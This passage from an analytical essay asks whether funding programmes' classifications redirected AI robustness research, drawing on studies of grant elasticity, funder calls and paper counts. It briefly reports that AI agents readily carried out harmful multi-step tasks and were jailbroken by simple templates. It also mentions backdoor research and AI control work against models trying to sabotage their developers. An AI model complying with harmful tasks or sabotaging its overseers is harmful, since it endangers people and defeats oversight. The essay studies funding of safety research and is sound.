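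Supporting the stronger claim that a classification changed what researchers did would require comparing their work before and after an award with the work of similar researchers who narrowly missed one. AISI asks applicants to offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", but applicants have a strong incentive to say that theirs qualifies.

GARD is the most likely case of a classification changing what was studied, because DARPA wrote detailed obligations into the work. A group that had only worked on photographs had to add audio or video. DARPA planned to evaluate the teams twice a year and talk to them every month. It also had GARD's public testbed built to its specification. This is fairly good evidence that GARD changed which tools exist, but it is harder to tell whether it changed the teams' ideas.

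The most ambitious claim is that a classification changed the field, including the work of researchers who never took the money, and that the change outlasted the grants. NSF set out "to create a community of researchers" who design safe systems and reason rigorously about them. *Science of Safe AI*, the agenda from the programme's 2025 workshop, proposes that designers of learning algorithms treat safety as a main objective alongside accuracy. The workshop and agenda are a start, but evidence of a new field would be later papers on the programme's problems by researchers it did not fund.

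### How much money it takes to move a scientist

The best evidence on whether targeted money redirects scientists comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists can send the NIH their own ideas or answer a call for work on a particular disease, population or method. Myers estimated how a scientist's decision to answer a call depended on the money available and on how close the call was to the scientist's earlier work. Myers measured closeness by comparing the wording of the call's objectives with that of the scientist's published abstracts. The model also allowed for competition, since a scientist who expects many rivals may not apply.

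According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), larger budgets attracted more applicants, but similarity to the call had a much larger effect. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times as large as that of being at the 80th percentile.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of Myers's working paper on how much funding it takes to change a scientist's direction. A change of one standard deviation, which Myers called qualitatively small, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies that the usual funding was about $333,000 a year. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) illustrates a change of this size with a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach.

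These figures are rough. Dinerstein also reports a premium of about 65%, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase. The abstract of the published version gives no figure and says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding".

Even so, robustness grants look small by comparison. Many of Open Philanthropy's early grants came to about $110,000 a year, a ninth of the extra $1 million. The smaller projects in the joint NSF programme could receive at most about $267,000 a year over three years. If robustness researchers were like Myers's biomedical scientists, these grants would mainly have attracted people who were already doing similar work. That fits Open Philanthropy's early grants, much of which went to established robustness researchers.

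Computer scientists may cost less to redirect than laboratory scientists, because they don't have to breed new animals or re-equip a laboratory. A group that attacks image classifiers can start attacking chatbots within weeks. The American Economic Association's summary also stresses the cost of redirecting scientists once their careers have begun. A grant that pays for doctoral students, as one of Cihang Xie's did, might therefore influence the students' choice of subject more than the professor's.

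Targeted grants may still more than make up for their extra cost, because Myers found that more productive scientists pursued them. The working paper had reached the more cautious conclusion that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. Dinerstein reports that the grants raised scientists' publications by 16% to 24%, but that many of the scientists returned to their earlier interests when the money ended. A funder could therefore get the papers it wanted without a lasting change in what the field studies.

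Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI safety funding. For part of the analysis, Myers built comparison groups from applications that went to the same NIH institute and the same kind of expert panel in the same year. An equivalent study of robustness would need the rejected applications to NSF, AISI and Open Philanthropy, along with the applicants' later papers.

### What happens after the award

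Research can also change direction after a grant begins. The 21 biomedical researchers interviewed for Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* described such changes between the award and the publications as common. Some changes followed a lucky finding or a failed experiment, and others came from a collaborator's suggestion. One interviewee compared some funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

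GARD's course was set in advance, with phases, numerical targets and twice-yearly evaluations. Open Philanthropy's early university grants gave researchers more freedom to change direction, so their one-line descriptions are a poor guide to the research that followed. Twenty-one interviews can't establish how often projects change course, but Coburn's advice seems sensible that funders who want to set a direction probably have to do more than offer money for work on a problem, for example by supporting collaboration and giving researchers longer-term security.

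Researchers may also have a career reason to keep working on the same subject. A study of science and technology found a "pivot penalty": the further researchers move from their earlier subjects, the less impact their work has. One reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing subject and other possible explanations, such as changes in what journals prefer. If the penalty is real, the safest way for researchers to respond to a new funding call is to continue the same research and change only how they introduce it.

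### What the counts can show

If a classification had changed the field, the change should appear in counts of papers or grants, but the available counts use categories too different to compare directly.

| Count | Number | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on adversarial machine learning, 2021 to July 2024, from NIST's taxonomy | Over 11,000 | Attacks and defences of many kinds, including privacy attacks |
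| Joint NSF programme, 2023 awards | 11 projects, $10.9 million | Safety without attackers |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | 20 projects | Effects of AI on society and infrastructure |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 60 projects, over £27 million | Risks from misaligned systems |
| AI Safety Fund, one group of awards | 11 grantees, over $5 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, agents and synthetic content |

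A paper on jailbreaks belongs in NIST's count. It would also suit the Challenge Fund, but the joint NSF programme excluded such work, and the Alignment Project would accept it only if it bore on misalignment. A total for "AI safety" or "robustness" can therefore rise because someone has widened the definition. NIST's total also combines work on images with work on language models, so it can't show whether one replaced the other.

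Direct funding on the scale of Open Philanthropy's sixteen early robustness grants could hardly have moved the whole field. The total was eleven thousand papers in 43 months, or about 256 a month. If each grant had led to 20 papers, which would be a lot for a grant that pays for one or two students, the resulting 320 papers would be about 3% of that total.

However, a few papers matter far more than the rest, and a funder may have the most influence by producing a test that others adopt. The clearest example is AgentHarm, which measures whether agents refuse harmful tasks with several steps. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK institute AISI, reports that leading models carried out such tasks surprisingly readily even without a jailbreak, and that simple jailbreak templates worked on agents without making them less competent. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited the test. Open Philanthropy's 2025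 guide then suggested that applicants build harder and more realistic tasks along the same lines. Its request thus took a definition of the problem, and a way of scoring it, directly from a government body.

The Alignment Project's growth is weaker evidence. The project awarded over £27 million in its first round, compared with the £15 million announced at its launch. The increase shows that its backers found more money and enough proposals they liked, but not how many of the researchers were new to the subject. The project's scope, set out in *Our priority research areas*, covers both stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions they may attempt and designing systems that don't attempt them. Someone who had worked on robustness for years could fit a proposal to either aim.

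Open Philanthropy claimed in its 2025 request for proposals that "many researchers" had switched into safety research over the previous few years. Narayanan (2025) forwarded the request to a mailing list at Auburn University in *request-for-proposals-technical-ai-safety-research*. Open Philanthropy also encouraged people who had barely thought about the request's topics to apply, though Myers's results suggest that such people are the least likely to do so. The claim about the field requires switches of this kind, but grants are only one possible reason for them. The arrival of chatbots in the same years is another.

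### Chatbots

Between the GARD solicitation and Open Philanthropy's 2025 request, much of the field's attention moved from altered photographs to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers then had a widely used system they could attack from a web browser, and its failures mattered to many people.

IARPA's TrojAI programme is a useful check on this explanation because it studied backdoors throughout. Its teams still moved from image classifiers to large language models once Meta's LLaMA made that possible. The funder's classification determined the kind of attack they studied, but which systems they attacked depended largely on the available technology. Coburn's interviewees described something similar in medicine, where institutions moved malaria researchers to COVID at short notice.

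In their 2025 assessment of the field, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini, Tramèr and a colleague expressed misgivings about the move to language models, but noted the argument in its favour that researchers are finally addressing real attackers. That argument is about which problems matter, so researchers could have accepted it whatever their funders wanted.

Not every funder shifted its focus to chatbots. In April 2025, an applicant asked whether DARPA's SABER programme would include large language models in its exercises. DARPA said no, because the focus was on discriminative AI, meaning systems that classify or detect things, though it added that experience of attacking language models was probably of some relevance. SABER's teams will therefore keep to vehicles and drones. A narrow definition backed by a contract can evidently keep research on the same subject when the technology changes,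 at least among the contractors. Several of those are defence companies, which might have chosen military systems anyway.

### Company research

Companies build the leading models and decide who can inspect them, so their influence on the subject could easily exceed that of any grant programme. They also have strong commercial reasons to study jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the UK institute's work starts from their products. For example, it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters meant to block jailbreaks.

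The grant totals in the table exclude companies' in-house research, and both NSF and the Challenge Fund restricted their grants to universities and non-profit organisations. Even the AI Safety Fund, whose grants the industry's Frontier Model Forum announces, gave out only a little over $5 million in that group of awards. Without figures for internal spending, nobody can say how much of the shift companies caused.

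If the classifications changed what people studied, the effect should be largest on grant-funded subjects with less commercial demand, such as a mathematical proof that a small robot stays within safe limits, or a public collection of defences that don't work. Work on prompt injection would probably have grown without any grants, because companies want to sell agents.

### New labels for old work

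Some of the apparent change may be only in wording. NSF asked applicants to the joint programme to begin their titles with "SLES", for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and returned any proposal that lacked a section called "Safety Plan". Every proposal that reached the reviewers therefore used the language of safety, including any that adapted an existing project. Counting the word "safety" in award titles or abstracts would show a large change even if no experiments had changed.

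A better test would be to compare the datasets, attacks and threat models in a researcher's papers from before and after the award, leaving out the introductions. The 2020 paper on thirteen broken defences suggests that labels are not a reliable guide to what was studied, because its researchers had support from three funders and the experiments would have been the same under any of the funders' labels.

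Researchers studying attacks did not need to relabel their work, because they could apply to NSF's security programme instead. According to EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018), that programme was funding defences for trained models five years before the joint programme excluded attackers. The exclusion therefore probably affected where researchers applied more than what they studied.

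### Discouragement

Another possibility is that researchers gave up on defending image classifiers because the defences kept failing. DARPA described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" in 2019, and attacks broke the thirteen defences in 2020.

The timing counts against this as the main explanation. If pessimism had driven people out of the field, it should have shrunk after 2019, but researchers produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and mid-2024. Discouragement might still explain why they moved from images to language models. On Rando and colleagues' account, though, anyone hoping for easier progress on defences would not have found it there, and Tramèr's doubts about models' resistance to prompt injection support that view. Publishing a new attack on a famous chatbot took much less effort than developing a defence, which may have been part of the appeal for researchers who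 despaired of defences.

### Funders who followed the research

Research may also have influenced the classifications. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes its list of research directions as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". In its guide to the areas, the entry on jailbreaks begins with two existing lines of research, one on models that pursue forbidden goals when a user tells them to and one on models that misbehave without instructions. The funder's distinction between security and safety thus came partly from earlier papers. NIST similarly adds attacks to its taxonomy after researchers have studied them.

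A match between a funder's categories and later papers is weak evidence that the categories caused the papers. Stronger evidence would be a subject that hardly anyone studied until a funder named it. AI control, which tests whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to sabotage its developers, comes closest. AISI called it a "nascent field" in 2025, and both AISI and Open Philanthropy asked for more work on it that year. Researchers had already published the first control evaluations by then, so the funders did not create the subject. But it was small enough that their money could make a visible difference, and counting control papers by groups with and without grants could show whether it did.
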